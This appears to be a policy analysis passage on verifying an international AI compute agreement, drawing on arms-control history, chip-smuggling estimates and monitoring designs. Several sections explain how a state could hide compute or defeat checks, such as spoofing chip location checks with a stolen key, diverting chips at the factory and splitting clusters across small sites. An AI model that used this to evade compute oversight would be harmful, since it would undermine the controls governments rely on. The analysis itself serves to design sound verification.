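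### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three visits a year and the United States asked for seven, according to an essay on AI verification in War on the Rocks, a national security publication.

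Suppose the instruments left 50 unexplained tremors in a year and one was a secret test. Inspectors who chose at random would have had a 6 percent chance of visiting it under the Soviet offer and a 14 percent chance under the American one. They could have improved their chances by choosing the most suspicious tremors. Neither government's proposed number of visits came from technical experts, and the essay describes both as political judgments about how much uncertainty to accept. More visits would have given more assurance but also more opportunity for espionage. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty wording. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the category that required intrusive verification.

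### How much monitoring two states can accept

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) model this problem as bargaining between two states, one that monitors and one that might secretly arm. In each period, the monitoring state either offers a settlement of their dispute or starts a costly conflict, which could be a war or an arms race. The other state decides whether to admit monitors, whether to accept the offer and whether to arm.

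An agreement has to meet two requirements. Monitoring must be good enough to deter the inspected state from cheating, but it must not strengthen the monitoring state so much that it would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. For two states that would otherwise end up in conflict, the requirements in simplified notation are:

Transparency: [p + t(1 − p)] × S ≥ p(N − C) − K

Security: M + pN + (1 − p)C₀ − K ≤ V

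An attempt to arm succeeds within one period with probability p. If it fails, monitors detect it with probability t. K is the cost of the attempt, adjusted for the delay before it brings any benefit, and N is what the inspected state can expect to get if the attempt succeeds. In a conflict, the monitoring state would get M and the inspected state would get C, or C₀ if it had kept the monitors out. V is the total value of peace, and S is the part of V that a conflict would destroy. Monitoring that reveals military secrets raises M and lowers C.

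Suppose peace is worth 10 in total, and an arms race would leave the monitoring state with 6 and the inspected state with 3. An attempt to arm by the inspected state would use up 0.25 and have a 10 percent chance of success, which would raise that state's expected value to 8.5. Without an agreement, the states would end up in an arms race, according to the formula in Coe and Vaynman's appendix. The security requirement is then M ≤ 6.7, so the monitoring state can gain at most 0.7 from what it learns.

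Whether an agreement is possible depends on how much advantage monitoring gives the monitoring state. The table assumes that this state can detect nothing without access, and that the inspected state loses whatever the monitoring state gains in a conflict.

| Advantage given away per 10 points of detection | Lowest detection rate that deters cheating | Highest detection rate that is safe | Agreement possible? |
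|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 25 percent | 70 percent | Yes |
| 0.3 | 33 percent | 23 percent | No |

In the second case, any monitoring good enough to deter cheating would tempt the monitoring state to break the agreement. The inspected state also needs closer watching, because monitoring has weakened it and it now has more to gain from arming. These invented numbers only show how the requirements interact, since nobody has estimated the values for AI.

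In the model, two states could always reach an agreement if monitoring revealed nothing useful in a conflict, however tempting it was to cheat. The inspected state could then safely allow enough access to expose cheating at once. Coe and Vaynman therefore regard this leakage of information as the main obstacle to arms control. Between the world wars, for example, Britain opposed inspections of land and air forces partly because they would have revealed how low its military stocks had fallen. The great powers did limit large warships, which took years to build and were easy for spies to observe.

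The arms races in Coe and Vaynman's case studies account for about 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries, but that figure doesn't measure how much of the spending the trade-off caused. The model also leaves out some problems that would matter for AI. It has no false alarms, which Coe and Vaynman say would make an agreement harder to sustain if they were frequent. It counts leaked information only if it affects a conflict, so it leaves out a company's lost trade secrets and a customer's lost privacy unless they change the balance of power.

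### Where AI datacenters fit

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe use two variables to explain why some technologies make the trade-off worse than others. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses. It depends on what the technology looks like, how states develop and deploy it, and how fast they can convert it from one use to the other. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. When a technology has many uses, an inspector is more likely to come across secrets unrelated to the agreement.

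Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 weapon technologies and compared them with the agreements that states had reached:

| | Few other uses | Many other uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | Long-range ballistic missiles: the best prospects for agreement | Warships: agreements that relied on intelligence or restricted inspections |
| Hard to distinguish | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons and anti-satellite weapons: almost no agreements |

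The nuclear example is encouraging because states let inspectors in even though the same plant can make reactor fuel or bomb material. Vaynman and Volpe argue that states do so because a visit to a reactor reveals little about the rest of a country's armed forces. They call the bottom right cell of the table the dead zone and expect AI to fall into it.

That prediction concerns military uses of AI. A cap on training size would apply to every model, so inspectors would not have to separate military from civilian work. A limit on the number of chips would also be relatively easy to verify. A rule about what the chips may compute is closer to the dead zone, because training and inference look so alike.

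Integration would remain high under either rule. War on the Rocks points out that one cluster may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. States could lower the risk by moving secret work to separate buildings. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, includes keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites among its best practices. But a rival would then want to know what the chips in those separate buildings were doing.

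Vaynman and Volpe call the challenges of controlling AI insurmountable. Harack and colleagues, however, think states cannot yet verify rules on datacenter computations but could after five years of serious effort, even if armies and intelligence agencies used the datacenters. They expect only limited success with AI-enabled weapons.

The disagreement is mainly about whether a verifier has to see inside an AI system to check it. Vaynman and Volpe assume that it must. Harack and colleagues would have machines check the computations and keep the contents private. Such a system needs what an essay in War on the Rocks calls filterability, meaning that the evidence of compliance must be separable from everything else, and the inspected party must be able to confirm what the verifier collected, kept and disclosed. According to the essay, whether compute monitoring could achieve this against a determined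 state is still conjecture.

Vaynman and Volpe suggest limiting behaviour where states can't verify limits on capabilities. For example, governments might agree not to use AI for certain cyberattacks, and then watch for the effects of such attacks. This would require no access to datacenters, but the other side could respond to a violation only after the damage was done. This approach would be a poor substitute for an agreement meant to prevent a dangerous model from being trained.

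### What each check could expose

The methods in earlier sections would expose different things to different people. The table is based on reasoning, because nobody has tested these systems for leaks at a working site.

| Check | What it could expose | Who could learn it |
|---|---|---|
| Visits and chip counts | The site's capacity, layout and weak points, such as a single cooling plant | Foreign inspectors, and probably their intelligence services |
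| Current sensors and power meters | When large experiments start and how often machines fail | Anyone who receives the readings |
| Network taps | Prompts, data and model weights, or only the timing and volume of traffic if the tap keeps just hashes | Anyone who controls the tap |
| Logs | Research priorities, algorithmic methods, military projects and customers' transcripts | The auditor, and any government that can choose which records to examine |
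| Re-running | Code, weights and prompts | The owner of the server |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | The property the parties agreed to prove, and when the model ran | Anyone who receives the proof |

Companies would worry most about model weights and algorithmic methods. A domestic competitor could profit from these as much as a foreign government could, and an auditor who later joined a competitor would take some knowledge with them. A company can't rely on its own government to protect all its interests, because the government might give up commercial secrets to get a treaty. Companies' interests also conflict with those of their customers, since an operator might prefer to hand over customers' chat transcripts if that let it keep its training code private.

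The people who typed those prompts would have no part in the negotiations. At the rate assumed earlier, a verifier would check 3,000 of a site's 300 million daily requests, or about 1.1 million a year. A person who sent ten requests a day would have roughly a 3.6 percent chance of being sampled at least once a year. If human inspectors read the samples, customers as a whole would lose substantial privacy. The loss would be much smaller if a machine re-ran the sampled requests and reported only whether the outputs matched.

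Hashes alone do not fully protect prompts either. A verifier who suspected someone had asked a particular short question could hash that question and look for a match. The operator can prevent this by adding a long random number to each prompt before the tap hashes it, and revealing the number only for the jobs the verifier picks.

Coe and Vaynman's model describes the national security interest. Foreign inspectors could learn how fast a state can assemble computing power in an emergency and which sites do military work. An inspector who traces the power cables to check for hidden data halls also learns which transformer a saboteur would have to destroy. Military planners might object even if the company was happy to admit the inspectors and no customer data was involved.

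### Ways to reveal less

The INF Treaty is a good precedent for managed access. In the first round of negotiations, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed letting inspectors go anywhere at any time. Soviet negotiators refused, and American officials eventually concluded that they couldn't accept their own proposal, because Soviet inspectors would have gained the same access to American plants. According to Coe and Vaynman, the CIA recommended dropping inspections altogether.

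In the second round, the United States proposed the kind of gate monitoring later used at Votkinsk, which could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one. Soviet political leaders had also come to believe that their military opposed inspections more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect real secrets. The treaty succeeded even though American officials knew that inspectors could miss some violations.

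Datacenter operators could similarly cover screens, set fixed routes for inspectors and keep them out of certain rooms. These limits would have little effect on a chip count if inspectors could still see every rack. A covered cabinet is a bigger problem because it could hide undeclared servers, and a power meter would show only whether they were running.

The parties could also limit inspectors to yes-or-no answers. Each answer carries at most one bit of information, but 20 answers can distinguish about a million possibilities, so a verifier that chose its questions freely could soon learn a great deal. Asking whether a training run exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP reveals little about the run, but asking about 20 carefully chosen thresholds would reveal its size almost exactly. The parties would therefore have to fix the questions in advance and limit how often the verifier could ask them. They would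 also need to prevent the verifier from deliberately causing checks to fail, since each failure could entitle it to see more.

Both sides would have to trust the machine that runs the checks. Harack and colleagues propose building a datacenter that both sides have verified, where privacy-preserving checks could run. The operator would worry about a hidden transmitter, and the verifier about a hidden switch that made the machine always report compliance. As a safeguard, the verifier could supply ten identical devices, and the operator could install one at random and take the other nine apart. If the verifier had tampered with one device, the operator would have a 90 percent chance of taking it apart. This would not help if all ten had the same flaw and the operator's engineers failed to recognise it.

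A neutral organisation could examine everything and report only whether the state had complied, which would in principle remove the trade-off. But Coe and Vaynman warn that a state might doubt the organisation's neutrality or fear that its rival would infiltrate it, as the United States reportedly did with UN inspections in Iraq.

### What a slow connection can protect

The parties could also limit how fast monitoring equipment can send data out of the site. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) calculates that a model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, would take more than three years to send over a link of 5 kilobits a second. The calculation concerns an operator who secretly sends data past network taps, but the same arithmetic applies to a monitoring device used to steal the operator's secrets.

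At 1 kilobit a second, the times differ enormously with the size of the secret:

| Secret | Size | Time to send |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of a large model | 1 trillion bytes | About 250 years |
| Weights of a 70-billion-parameter model | 70 billion bytes | About 18 years |
| A program for training models | 1 million bytes | 2.2 hours |
| A two-page description of a new training method | 5,000 bytes | 40 seconds |
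| An encryption key | 32 bytes | About a quarter of a second |

A speed limit would therefore protect model weights very well but give almost no protection to a short algorithmic secret or a customer's prompt. An inspector could even memorise the main idea of a new training method.

To protect short secrets, the parties would have to control what the device sends as well as how fast it sends it. The operator could insist on reading every report before it left the building. If the operator could also work out what the correct report should be, it could block any message that differed, and a device built to leak secrets could hide very little in its reports. The operator could easily check a message such as "yes, all 3,000 samples matched" in this way, but not a stream of detailed power readings.

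Enforcing a limit against hidden links is harder. MIRI proposes metal enclosures, radio jamming, sensors and surprise inspections, and expects these to limit covert traffic to a few kilobits per second for less than 1 percent of the cluster's cost. This estimate is based on three weeks of research, and no one has yet tested it in a datacenter.

### What better analysis could find in old data

New technology can make monitoring less intrusive, because a satellite or remote sensor may reveal activity that once took a visit to detect. But War on the Rocks argues that the same analytic systems that detect a prohibited training run can also extract secrets from data that looked harmless when the parties agreed to share it.

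Even if an operator reported only the total number of chips in use each hour, the reports could reveal how often a laboratory runs large experiments, and sudden drops could reveal how reliable its equipment is. An analyst who combined the reports with satellite images, job advertisements and research publications might estimate when the next model would be ready. A rival could also store the reports and analyse them years later with better AI, so the inspected state would have to consider what future systems might find.

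This makes the trade-off harder to settle in advance. Coe and Vaynman's requirements depend on how much military advantage each level of monitoring gives away, and better analysis could increase that advantage without any change to the treaty. The parties could respond by reporting less often, rounding the figures and deleting raw readings after a check. Weekly totals would hide much of the daily pattern, but they would be nearly useless for catching the seven-hour training run described earlier. The best arrangement is probably to analyse detailed readings inside the site, release only the result and destroy the readings under joint supervision.

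### Private sites and search warrants

Most large AI datacenters belong to companies, so an international agreement would have to fit domestic law on private property. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 raised a similar problem. Vaynman and Volpe note that chemical weapons had a narrow military role but the chemical industry was involved in much of the civilian economy, and that companies pressed for limits on inspections to protect their trade secrets.

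The convention requires a state facing a challenge inspection to allow the greatest access it can, but lets it take account of its constitutional rules on property rights and searches. A state that gives less than full access must make every reasonable effort to resolve the suspicion by other means. When the US Senate approved the convention in 1997, it required officials to obtain a warrant if a site's owner refused consent. A routine inspection would then need an administrative warrant, while a challenge inspection would need a criminal search warrant, for which a judge must find probable cause, meaning specific grounds to suspect a violation.

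The same standard could hinder inspections under an AI agreement. An unusual power reading might justify a closer look under the treaty but fail to convince an American judge, particularly if the sensor could show only that the work was undeclared. The 24-hour deadline for challenge inspections in MIRI's draft would leave little time to argue this in court.

Governments could avoid many of these disputes by making consent to inspection a condition of a licence to operate a large datacenter. Customers who rent the chips might still object that the owner cannot consent to a search of their data. Governments would be sensible to settle this before an agreement takes effect, because a company could otherwise delay an inspection by going to court, without breaking any rule.

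### The surveillance objection and the case for openness

Some critics attacked one proposal for tracking AI chips as an "Orwellian dystopia" or a "global panopticon". The blogger Scott Alexander replies in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* that the rules would resemble existing American controls on addictive medicines such as Xanax. Drug factories and pharmacies must register and accept inspections, and most people never notice. Alexander argues that chip regulation should be easier to enforce because there are fewer chip factories and larger companies own them.

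The proposal would exempt phones and laptops. By its estimate, training one frontier model on them would take 5 to 10 percent of all such devices in the world, which nobody could assemble in secret. If production roughly doubled, governments might have to limit sales or require chips that cannot train AI. Alexander also concedes one direct loss of freedom, a ban on training new open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

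The comparison with medicines is convincing for chips and buildings. It is less reassuring for personal records, because in Alexander's example pharmacies enter each sale in a database that every doctor in the state can read. People also tell chatbots things they would not tell a pharmacist. A registry of chip owners would affect a few companies, but a government with access to chat transcripts could use them against its critics, whatever reason it first gave for collecting them. An agreement could reduce this danger by forbidding the transfer of prompts to police and intelligence agencies and by requiring transcripts to stay on the operator's machines.

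*Plan A*, the AI Futures Project proposal that Alexander defends, recommends total transparency for AI research and development, whereas other designs try to protect research secrets. In its scenario, all AI research becomes public, dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, and governments can see what is happening well enough to enforce limits. According to *Plan A*, secrecy is part of the danger because it lets companies race unseen and could leave a tiny group in control of the most powerful systems.

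Publishing all research would make verification easier, because training code would no longer contain secret algorithms that inspectors could steal or leak. However, a state that believed its lead could become permanent would have little reason to give it up by publishing, and countries outside the agreement could use the published methods too. Even with publication, inspections could still expose customers' private conversations, and a map of a datacenter's power supply would still be useful to an attacker.

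## Finding undeclared compute from outside

Every check described so far starts at a declared site. To find undeclared sites, a government would have to hear from people who know about them or use national technical means, which are its own ways of observing another country without that country's cooperation. IFP argues that verification technology can work only if each party is highly confident that the other has no large unreported datacenters. It also expects intelligence agencies to play a large part if governments reach an agreement before the technology is ready, and compares the task to tracking nuclear material in support of the IAEA.

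Investigators have documented chip smuggling in some detail, but the limits given below for satellites and heat images are estimates based on power use and size, not measurements.

### Images, heat and electricity

An H100 needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, so the imaginary datacenter of 100,000 chips would draw about 140 megawatts. It would need its own substation, a large amount of cooling equipment and many months of construction. The sharpest commercial satellites can distinguish objects about 30 centimetres across, so an analyst could watch the building go up and count the cooling units. Independent researchers already follow the largest AI datacenters this way and estimate their power from the cooling equipment. But they can often start from a company announcement or a building permit, which a state hiding a site would not publish.

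An image also can't show what is inside a building. A datacenter that stores photographs looks much like one that trains models. A state could also put its chips in an existing factory, or next to an aluminium smelter that already uses several hundred megawatts.

Heat is harder to hide, because nearly all the electricity a chip uses ends up as heat, but it is easy to miss at a small site. 5,000 chips with their cooling would give off about 7 megawatts, less than the 10 megawatts or so that strong midday sun delivers to a hectare of ground. The heat would be easier to detect at night, but an analyst would still have to distinguish the site from nearby bakeries, laundries and foundries.

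Electricity meters are more precise, but the grid operator holds the readings, and a government that wants to hide a site can usually tell the operator to withhold or change them. Grid data is therefore more useful for catching a company that is deceiving its own government than for catching a rival state.

| Chips at the site | Approximate power | What might reveal it from outside |
|---|---|---|
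| 100,000 | 140 megawatts | Satellite images of construction, power lines and cooling |
| 5,000 | 7 megawatts | Heat at night or a large grid connection, if analysts already suspect the address |
| 1,000 | 1.4 megawatts | Purchase records or people, since the building could pass for an ordinary business |
| 16 | 22 kilowatts | Almost nothing |

Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and public information as supplements that are less robust than their main methods. That seems right for the lower rows of the table, but it may be too pessimistic for a new site of 100,000 chips, because the construction would be hard to disguise.

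### Public records and people who talk

Public records can reveal a lot about projects that their backers are not trying to hide. The *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025), by the commercial intelligence company Strider and the US think tank SCSP, identified more than 750 exaFLOPS of projected computing capacity in China, well above official targets. One exaFLOPS is 10¹⁸ operations a second, so this would equal about 750,000 H100s if the figure refers to the number format usually used for training. The report found 856 organisations involved, at least 88 of them with documented ties to the Chinese military, the defence industry or organisations under US sanctions. Because the total is a projection, it includes chips that may never arrive.

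Human sources can reveal a site of any size. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence useful for all four of their checks, including the search for hidden sites, but rate the effectiveness of all three as unclear. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need no new technology, and intelligence agencies may be able to work without the other side's consent. Whether whistleblowing works depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are.

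Suppose 200 people know about a hidden datacenter and each has a 0.5 percent chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one reports it that year is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. If only 20 people know, the chance falls to about 10 percent. A government that chose its staff for loyalty might cut each person's chance to 0.05 percent, which would lower the yearly chance to about 10 percent even with 200 people. A secret project is therefore more likely to be exposed as it grows and as the years pass, but a small, well-chosen team could keep quiet for a long time.

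Intelligence is also hard for other countries to check. A government that learned of a site from a spy might be unable to prove its accusation without exposing the spy.

### What smuggling investigations have found

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The smuggling that followed is the best available evidence on how well outsiders can track chips whose owners want to hide them.

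Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle figure is about 3 percent of the world's AI compute at that date and a third of China's. The estimate covers only chips that physically entered China, not those that Chinese companies rent abroad.

Epoch AI made the estimate in two ways. It first listed publicly alleged cases of diverted or missing chips, totaling nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced this total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then scaled it up to account for undetected cases. The detection rate is mostly a guess. Epoch AI chose a middle value of about 25 percent, based partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. The range is 10 to 80 percent in the main text but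 10 to 60 percent in a footnote.

The second method started from the black market inside China. Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers (probably between 38 and 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each sold in a year (which could be from about 200 to 12,000), then added an allowance for buyers who arranged their own imports.

| Estimate of chips smuggled through 2025 | Middle value, in H100-equivalents | 90 percent range |
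|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, from diversion cases | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Epoch AI, from resale in China | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Epoch AI, combined | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| ChinaTalk, a newsletter | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |

The agreement between these estimates is less reassuring than it looks, because Epoch AI's resale model and ChinaTalk's estimate both build on earlier work by Grunewald and Fist at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a US think tank. An error in that work could affect both. Epoch AI also averaged simulated results from its two methods to get its combined range, which made that range narrower.

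Individual cases show how chips disappear. In the largest alleged case, US prosecutors say that employees sent $2.5 billion of servers from the American manufacturer Supermicro to a front company, which passed most of them on to China. In the indictment, prosecutors explicitly trace only $510 million worth to China. In another case, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found the equivalent of only about 86,000 when it catalogued the equipment at Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has established publicly where the other 50,000 are.

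CNAS (2025) describes a smuggler who reportedly handled an order of 2,400 H100s worth $120 million for a Chinese customer. According to Epoch AI, the order was large enough that Nvidia staff had to visit to check that the equipment was properly installed. A seller's visit can confirm that chips arrived somewhere, but the owner can move them afterwards.

The number of chips smugglers try to ship also differs from the number that arrive. The Wire China reported on the prosecution of a ring that sought to smuggle about 7,000 chips, in which one man pleaded guilty and two others pleaded not guilty. Epoch AI's list includes only 1,776 chips for Hao Global, the company in that case, because the plea deal indicates that this many reached China.

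Trade records alone reveal very few smuggled chips. C4ADS (2026), a US nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese procurement records and Southeast Asian trade data. It found 56 restricted Nvidia chips that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought in about six months, and 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million in total that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. At the H100 price assumed earlier, those shipments would contain roughly 500 chips, about a thousandth of the number Epoch AI thinks smugglers moved. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the problem, since it counted only chips that the documents named explicitly.

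### An opening inventory with a third missing

An agreement would begin with each side listing its chips. The United States might check China's list against records of legal imports and Chinese production. Epoch AI's figures imply that those records would cover about 1.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. With smuggled chips included, the total is about 1.9 million, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8 million. The records would therefore leave out about a third of China's compute, though the share could be as low as a fifth or more than half.

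These chips are missing from American records, but the Chinese government may know where many of them are and could declare them. Selling them is legal inside China, according to Epoch AI, so owners have little reason to hide them from Beijing. Owners and brokers might still fear American prosecution, so the agreement would probably need an amnesty for past smuggling in return for a full declaration.

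An amnesty would not show whether a country had declared all its chips. If China declared 600,000 chips that American records had missed, that would almost exactly match Epoch AI's estimate. But another 600,000 could remain hidden, and the total would still be within the estimate's range.

China would face a different problem in checking the American list, because the US government could buy chips for a secret site directly from an American company, without smuggling. Chinese analysts could learn more from public documents than American analysts can, but to find a classified purchase they would need a spy or access to the sales records of Nvidia and its manufacturers.

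### Following chips from the factory

Scher and Thiergart would focus on tracking chips rather than finding secret datacenters. They would still monitor datacenters, but they expect chip tracking to be more reliable. Covert sites may be hard to detect, and searching for them becomes less useful if many small datacenters can train one model together. Chips are also closer to what the agreement limits, and their supply chain has few companies. Tracking them would require locating every chip at one point in time and then keeping it under observation.

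Under the AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, the United States and China would tell the few companies that design and make AI chips to supply only licensed customers (Alexander, *Introducing Plan A*, 2026). Auditors from both countries would work in the factories and check that every new chip went to a datacenter open to inspection.

Those auditors would have to count finished chips, because raw materials give too rough a figure. A silicon wafer has room for about 60 chips the size of an H100, and some are always defective. If a factory processed 100,000 wafers and reported that 60 percent of the chips worked when 65 percent did, it could divert 300,000 chips without any gap in its wafer records. Auditors could catch this by watching the final tests, or by comparing reported output with deliveries of the special memory each chip needs, which only a few companies make.

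Factory tracking works well for future production, but it can't find chips that left the factory before the auditors arrived. Those older chips become a smaller share of the total as production grows. Epoch AI's estimated 660,000 chips were 3 percent of the world's compute in 2025, but they would be 0.33 percent of a stock of 200 million.

### What a signal's delay can prove

After a chip leaves the factory, a verifier could check its location remotely. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with its secret key and sends it back, and the server measures how long this takes. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, so the chip can be no farther away than

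distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2.

If a server in Singapore queries a chip and receives the reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,500 kilometres, which rules out mainland China. The round trip to a chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 17 milliseconds, or about 26 over optical fibre.

The test gives only a maximum distance. A slow answer could come from a distant chip or from a nearby one on a congested network. The time the chip takes to sign also delays the answer, and each millisecond of delay adds 150 kilometres to the possible distance. To confirm that a chip is within 300 metres, a verifier would need an answer within two millionths of a second. Location checks are therefore better at showing that a chip has not left a country than at showing which building it is in. Under an agreement with China, where a hidden hall might be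 next to a declared one, inspectors would still have to count the chips on site.

Scher and Thiergart consider theft of the secret key the main security problem. Someone who extracted the key could put it in a small device in Singapore, which would answer promptly while the chip worked in Shenzhen. Chips also stop answering when they fail. If a verifier tracked ten million chips and 3 percent failed each year, an owner could hide working chips among the 300,000 failures unless the rules required proof that each silent chip had been destroyed.

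Laws and commercial products for locating chips have developed slowly. The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require location verification for exported advanced chips. Nvidia has developed optional location software for customers who want to monitor their own chips, but a smuggler would not install it. In September 2026, C4ADS was still calling for meaningful checks on buyers after a sale.

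Enforcement officers have used simpler methods in the meantime. *US Reportedly Hid Trackers in Shipments to Monitor AI Chips Diverted* (Crouse, 2025) cites a Reuters report that US authorities hid tracking devices in selected shipments of Dell and Supermicro servers, mostly in the packaging and sometimes inside the servers. The trackers can expose a smuggling route, but a buyer who finds one can throw it away, and nobody could follow millions of chips this way.

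### A covert project of 500,000 chips

The AI Futures Project has made the most detailed public estimates of how much compute a state could hide. It thinks about 99 percent of AI compute is in large datacenters that states could declare. It also estimates, with 80 percent confidence, that if China began diverting chips a year before an agreement and the United States carried out the plan competently, China could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute without leaving unambiguous evidence. Alexander says the two governments could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips, which leaves 1.5 percent untraced, close to the top of that range. In one branch of the *Plan A* scenario, a covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, or 0.25 percent of the world's roughly 200 million.

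| Share hidden | Amount, if the world has 200 million H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| 0.1 percent (the optimistic end of the range) | 200,000 |
| 0.25 percent (the covert project in the scenario) | 500,000 |
| 1.4 percent (the pessimistic end) | 2.8 million |
| 3 percent (Epoch AI's middle estimate of the smuggled share in 2025) | 6 million |

The smuggling record suggests that 0.1 percent is too optimistic to plan around. If all of Megaspeed's missing chips went to China, they alone would amount to about 111,000 H100-equivalents, roughly 0.5 percent of the world's compute in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved 480,000 in 2025 alone, almost as many as the scenario's whole covert project, with no known help from a state. If the 660,000 chips smuggled by the end of 2025 were all still working and undeclared in 2029, they would exceed the scenario's figure even without new diversion.

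Some of the assumptions in *Plan A* are more favourable than the record supports. The estimate depends on competent American enforcement, which has been weak so far, and on customer records, which a chain of resellers can make worthless. It assumes China has a year to prepare, though a state that expected an agreement could start earlier. *Plan A* also refers to "unambiguous evidence", but the United States might suspect a diversion well before it could prove one, and would then have to decide whether to act on suspicion alone.

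Other considerations make the estimate more plausible. Smugglers have been evading American export rules with no enforcement by China. Under an agreement, China would have promised to help account for the chips, and every factory and large buyer would face audits. Many of the chips smuggled by 2025 would be worn out or obsolete by 2029, and a hidden site would struggle to get replacements. Much of the smuggled stock is probably in ordinary commercial use, so moving it to a secret site would take chips away from companies that might complain.

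A planner should probably allow for 1 percent or more at the start of an agreement and expect the share to fall as audited production grows. Even 1 percent would give a covert project far less compute than its open competitors, who in the scenario use about half of the 200 million for AI research. The AI Futures Project is confident that governments would find any covert project by 2040, but this depends partly on better lie detectors, which don't exist yet. Baker and colleagues warn that such technology could be abused.

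### Spreading the chips over many sites

A covert project could split 500,000 chips among 100 sites that each hold 5,000 chips and use 7 megawatts, or among 500 sites of 1,000 chips, which satellites would have little chance of detecting. Developers could train one model across such sites using the compressed updates described earlier, though less efficiently than at a single site. Scher and Thiergart expect a state to try this if an agreement banned large training runs, and conclude that monitoring even fairly small datacenters may be necessary.

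A project with 500,000 chips would need more than 31,000 separate buildings to stay below the 16-H100 registration threshold in MIRI's draft agreement. Each building would need power, an internet connection and someone to repair the machines, so far more people could reveal the project. The threshold makes it impractical to spread chips this widely, but it doesn't help anyone find a site of 1,000 chips whose owner has ignored the rule.

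How much this matters depends on what the agreement forbids. At 40 percent of their peak speed, 5,000 H100s would reach the training limit in MIRI's draft, 10²⁴ FLOP, in about six days, and 1,000 would reach it in 29. Competing with the leading developers in *Plan A* might take hundreds of thousands of hidden chips, but the chips in a single ordinary-looking building could be enough to exceed MIRI's limit. Outside observation is therefore a reasonable way to verify an agreement that aims to prevent a rival from overtaking everyone else, but it is poorly suited to catching every run above 10²⁴ FLOP.

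### When a fixed stock becomes more dangerous

Better algorithms would make hidden chips more useful each year. If the compute needed for a given capability halved every year, 500,000 hidden chips could do after five years what 16 million can do today. According to Alexander, the AI Futures Project calculates that a covert project with 1.5 percent of the world's compute would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion (AI systems rapidly improving themselves) and gain a decisive advantage. He adds that once anyone can train a dangerous model on a university laboratory's equipment, states that distrust each other could not verify any agreement. *Plan A* therefore treats verification as a way to gain a decade or two.

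In the AI Futures Project's online discussion of the scenario, one reader objected that researchers might discover an algorithm efficient enough to run a superhuman system on modest hardware. He wanted governments to restrict the publication of AI research, whereas *Plan A* would make it public. Another participant replied that about 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of compute, which a small covert project would lack. Nobody offered a measurement that could settle the question, which may be the most important uncertainty about hidden compute.

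Another problem with the objection is that both governments would learn of any very efficient algorithm if American and Chinese officials sat in each other's laboratories to keep research secret, as the reader proposed. Either government could then run it on a few chips hidden from the other.

*Plan A* would slow algorithmic progress while letting the world's stock of chips grow, so that any hidden stock became a smaller share of the total. One participant preferred to limit the supply of chips tightly and let algorithmic progress continue at a slower pace, and thought this could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. Under those limits, chips already hidden would remain a larger share of the world's compute than under *Plan A*. But by 2029 *Plan A* would leave some 200 million H100-equivalents in declared datacenters, and any government that stopped cooperating would already have its share of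 them running.

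## When states refused inspectors: Iraq, North Korea, Iran and New START

The evidence on refused inspections comes from weapons control, where states have refused inspectors many times. In a few cases, later events showed what the refusing state had been doing. The official reports are fairly clear about what inspectors saw and when they lost access. Motives are harder to establish because governments seldom explain honestly why they refused access.

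### Iraq, 1991 to 2003

After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council required it to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes and all missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. The IAEA checked the nuclear part, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), checked the rest. On paper, inspectors from both bodies could go to any site at any time, and Iraq had no right to refuse.

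Iraq refused inspectors access within weeks. In June 1991, Iraqi soldiers fired over the heads of inspectors who were trying to photograph a convoy of trucks carrying undeclared machines for enriching uranium. In September, inspectors found papers describing a nuclear weapons programme and would not hand them back, so Iraqi forces held the inspectors in a Baghdad car park for four days. In both incidents, Iraq was trying to hide a real weapons programme.

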